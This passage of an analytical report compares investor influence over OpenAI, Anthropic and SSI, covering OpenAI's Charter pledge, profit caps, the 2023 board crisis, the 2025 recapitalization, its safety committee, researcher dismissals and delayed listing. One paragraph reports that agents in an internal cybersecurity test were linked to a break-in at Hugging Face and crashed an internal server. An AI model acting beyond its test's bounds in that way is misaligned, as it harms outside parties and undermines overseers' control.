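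Anthropic's old pledge would only have made it wait until its safeguards were ready, so it never promised as much as OpenAI, whose pledge would make it give up the race. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to building AGI, and its pledge applies only if the rival gets that close before OpenAI does. In 2026 the leading labs were so evenly matched that each could plausibly say nobody was ahead of it. Anthropic's current promises to delay have a similar loophole.

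It's unclear whether OpenAI still means to keep the promise. Altman left it out of *Our principles* (April 2026), writing only that OpenAI might sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in September, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed its restructuring plans. The coalition also notes that Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, the late stage that worried OpenAI in 2018 has already begun.

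### Investors with capped returns

By 2019 OpenAI had decided that it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. It created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped each investor's return. OpenAI (2019) set the cap for its first investors at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Investors also had to sign a statement that OpenAI's Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another careful organization to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing.

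OpenAI later said the cap was partly meant to reduce the temptation to release something catastrophically dangerous. Suppose an investor put in $10 million and the cap limits their return to $1 billion. A careful launch would certainly make the stake worth $1 billion, while a reckless one would make it worth either $3 billion or nothing, with equal odds. Without the cap, the reckless launch is worth $1.5 billion on average, so the investor prefers it. The cap lowers that average to $500 million, which makes the careful launch the better choice for the investor.

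The cap has this effect only when an investor's return approaches it. An investor whose stake has grown fivefold under a hundredfold cap still wants growth as much as any shareholder does. Lower caps would work sooner, and OpenAI seems to have had some. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were down to single-digit multiples. Press reports in 2023 said that a rule change would raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025, which would double them in about four years.

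### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors supported the decision, including Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded SSI. Some reports linked the dismissal to safety, but a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that it resulted from a loss of trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development. The episode is therefore good evidence of who had power over the company, though it reveals little about what happens when a board delays a model.

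Investors had almost no formal power over OpenAI's board. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat, and it learned of Sam Altman's dismissal only shortly before the public did. Within three days, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and was ready to take other OpenAI staff. Thrive Capital and other investors pressed for Altman's return, and some reportedly looked into suing the board.

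Gioino (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, which the crisis put in doubt. Sutskever signed the employees' letter too and said he regretted his part in dismissing Altman.

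The board gave in after five days. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The statements signed by investors had protected the board's legal right to act against the investors' interests, but did not oblige employees to stay. Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave credible because they could continue similar work with the same leader and plenty of computing power. Without it, many would have had to choose between staying and looking for jobs separately.

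During the crisis, the board also reportedly asked Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. This is probably the closest OpenAI has come to joining another safety-focused lab, though the board seems to have been looking for a new chief executive more than acting under the Charter.

### The 2025 recapitalization

Investors pressured OpenAI more effectively through contracts than through votes. In the company's October 2024 funding round, they reportedly gained the right to ask for their money back if it didn't convert its for-profit arm within two years. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion round in 2025, could hold back a large part of the money if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of that year. OpenAI had its own reasons to want a simpler structure, but these terms made keeping the old one very expensive.

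In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into an independent public benefit corporation, leaving the nonprofit to do charitable work. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, objected to the loss of nonprofit control. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. The table, based mainly on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), compares the proposal with what came before and after.

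| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Runs the company | None beyond its shares | Appoints the directors and can block unsafe releases |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

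Investors got what they most wanted, the end of the caps on their returns. The change may help or hurt the nonprofit, depending on how much OpenAI ends up being worth. Suppose the old caps limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $20 billion under the old rules and would receive $260 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received just over $9 trillion before and would receive $2.6 trillion now, not counting the warrant. On these numbers, the old deal is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is worth more than about $1.3 trillion.

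The nonprofit's incentives changed too, because the warrant gives it more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could make the nonprofit favor speed when caution would be better for the public. The incentive isn't entirely new, since its largest gains under the caps also came from enormous success, but with a deadline, the nonprofit could now miss out on the extra shares by delaying. OpenAI also agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025).

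### Who controls OpenAI now

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of stock that lets it appoint every director of the public benefit corporation. It can also remove directors. Shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote, but the Foundation would choose the replacements. Shareholders other than the Foundation held 74% after the restructuring. If votes follow shareholdings, they would have needed about nine-tenths of their votes to reach two-thirds without the Foundation. They would also have needed Microsoft, which owned roughly 27%.

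The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. Anthropic's directors have no such rule. California must also receive 21 days' notice before the OpenAI Foundation agrees to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors, and the attorney general can take disputes over the memorandum to court.

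The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board but can attend its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

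Critics doubted that the Foundation would use these powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory," because no one had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was an obvious attempt to do so, though it failed. Better evidence against his claim comes from Kolter's 2026 testimony in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He reported no resistance from the company.

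That is more than Anthropic's Trust is known to have done. But Kolter didn't say which models the committee delayed or for how long, so outsiders can't estimate how much the delays set OpenAI back. Short delays to finish a safety test might have almost no effect. It's also unclear what counts as a safety and security decision, because OpenAI hasn't published the contract that gives the committee its approval right.

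The Hugging Face break-in raised doubts about how much the committee knew. According to Not For Private Gain, on June 27, 2026, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test but advised that the company didn't need to stop the test. After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI fixed it and resumed testing three days later. Nobody outside the company knows whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no sign that they had their own staff. The committee's clearest power is over releases, but this failure happened in internal testing before release.

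The two boards also have almost the same members. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only Foundation director who didn't also serve on the corporation's board, though OpenAI had to name a second by late October. As Foundation directors, the others had to oversee decisions they had made for the company.

### What the legal comparison favors

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and the doctoral candidate Idan Reiter compare OpenAI and Anthropic in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a 2026 paper that Gioino describes. They found that only three for-profit businesses, the two AI labs and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, have what they call mission guardians, people who can override investors for the sake of a company's purpose.

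When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the license of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Several American states withdrew pension money from Unilever, and its shares fell by more than a fifth in six months, although a failed attempt to buy another business also hurt them. Unilever then gave the Israeli company permanent rights to the brand, against the directors' wishes, and later separated from its ice cream business.

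Fried thinks OpenAI's directors made a similar mistake in 2023. They believed Altman couldn't be trusted to run OpenAI safely, but he returned, they lost their seats, and many safety researchers left. Fried doubts the 2025 restructuring solved the problem, because the Foundation's directors are barely more constrained than the old board. He also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen their terms if these make it hard to go public at a good price. California would have to agree, because neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent.

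Fried prefers Anthropic's design because a large enough majority of its investors could dissolve the Trust. He expects trustees who know this to back down when investors strongly object. This is a sensible way to prevent the kind of fight that damaged Unilever, but it is a serious weakness if the Trust is meant to let Anthropic make an expensive decision that investors oppose, such as a delay.

The comparison also predates Anthropic's listing. The founders once shared the power to overrule the Trust with investors, but since November they have apparently shared it with employees. By Fried's reasoning, the trustees would now be careful not to upset Anthropic's staff. The events of 2023 suggest that they would have had to be careful anyway, because employees can defeat a board by leaving, regardless of the company's charter.

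His argument from OpenAI's failure also has limits. In 2023 the directors fired a popular leader at a bad time for anyone hoping to sell shares, and they gave the staff and the public very little explanation. A board that delayed one model and explained the specific danger might have kept much more support.

### Three dismissals and two explanations

OpenAI's treatment of its safety staff came under scrutiny in October 2026, after it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

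The three gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

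OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers shared, so outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth. The accounts could both be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to warn an evaluator. A lab also has good reasons to keep some details secret, such as those that would help a thief. But OpenAI could have described the kind of information involved without revealing it, which would have made its explanation easier to judge.

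The dispute matters for the evaluators Altman had promised to admit in September because, however much access they get, they will depend on staff who know where to look and feel free to tell them. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made colleagues more reluctant to disagree openly about safety. There is no sign that investors influenced the decision, although OpenAI was trying to raise a large sum at the time.

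### A postponed listing

On September 11, 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year, calling it "an ill-advised moment" given everything happening with safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He added that OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure so it could make decisions that weren't obviously good for shareholders.

This is weak evidence of caution because OpenAI was already leaning toward a 2027 listing in June, before it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Ma mentions that SpaceX's shares had fallen quickly after an early jump, which also made it a poor time to sell. Safety may have strengthened a decision that OpenAI had mostly made for other reasons.

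OpenAI went on raising money privately, with less success than it had hoped:

| 2026 | OpenAI's private fundraising |
|---|---|
| September | Seeks $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion |
| October | Lowers the valuation to $1.25 trillion; investors from the United Arab Emirates and the fund Coatue are to lead |
| Early November | Has reportedly raised $11 billion |
| December 1 | Seeks no more than $20 billion; listing expected in the first half of 2027 |

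The October and November figures come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, and Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. The other figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), which reports that OpenAI lowered its targets because investors were less interested than it had expected.

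Staying private spares OpenAI from quarterly reports and a daily share price. But the company has to rely on the few funds that can each invest billions, and those funds have more influence while a round is unfinished. A fund that dislikes a safety delay can wait to commit its money. OpenAI could resist this pressure more easily if it had as much cash as Anthropic.

### Safe Superintelligence and the lab without a product

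Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded SSI the next month with Daniel Gross, an investor and former Apple executive, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. They said SSI would build nothing else until it had built a safe superintelligence. They wrote that its work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures," with no product cycles to distract it.

SSI still needed investors. In September 2024 it raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion, from firms including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia. In April 2025 it reportedly raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, in a round led by Greenoaks, and Alphabet and Nvidia also invested. SSI had no revenue, so the higher price rested entirely on what it might achieve. An investor who requires a 20% annual return should pay roughly $32 billion for a 5% chance of owning a company worth $4 trillion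 in ten years.

SSI would lose no sales by pausing, and it spends far less than its rivals. The $3 billion it had raised would cover about 16 days of Anthropic's computing commitments for the coming year. But because SSI has no income, it depends on investors for every dollar it spends, and a delay that made them doubt its chances would lower its value just as it would for a lab with customers. So although SSI isn't under pressure to release its next product, it still has to look like a winner before its next funding round.

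SSI's small budget also limits how much it can do. Sutskever argued in November 2025 that SSI was less far behind larger labs in research than it looked, because those labs spend much of their computing power on serving customers and developing products. That may have been true of testing new ideas, but SSI would need far more money if it ever had to train a model as large as its rivals' models, and many investors would probably ask when it expected to earn revenue.

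In the same interview, Sutskever was less certain about the original plan. He still saw an advantage in avoiding the daily competition, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said SSI might change course if superintelligence took a long time, or because people need to see powerful AI in use to understand it. His second reason resembles OpenAI's case for releasing its models gradually. These remarks made the promise conditional, but they don't show whether SSI still held to it in late 2026.

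SSI also has weaker formal protection from investors than its founders' statement suggests. Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Mira Murati, another former OpenAI executive who started a lab, gave anyone the power to override investors for the sake of a mission. The promise to sell nothing therefore depends mainly on Sutskever and on whatever voting rights SSI's investors have, which aren't public.

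### What investors could do about a delay

Suppose each lab decided to hold back its best model for a year. Investors would have quite different ways to respond:

| Lab | Formal power over the board | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in November 2023 | None | Hire the staff, withhold money or computing power, threaten to sue |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | Remove up to a third of the directors each year, but not choose their replacements | Stay out of the current round or the listing |
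| Anthropic since its listing | None, unless the founders are deadlocked | Sell shares, or refuse to buy new ones |
| SSI | Not public | Refuse to fund the next round |

On these terms, Anthropic's investors have the least power over the board, and the company can go the longest before needing them again. OpenAI has stricter rules about safety, but its need for cash could force a decision sooner. Even if no shareholder tried to remove a director, OpenAI would find it hard to delay for a year with a funding round unfinished and a listing planned for the first half of 2027.

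SSI could probably wait out a year most easily, if its staff stayed. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in 2025, and after Sutskever refused, it hired Gross, who was then SSI's chief executive. A rival with enough money can use a long delay to recruit the people a small lab depends on, without buying any of the lab's shares. Microsoft similarly offered to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023.
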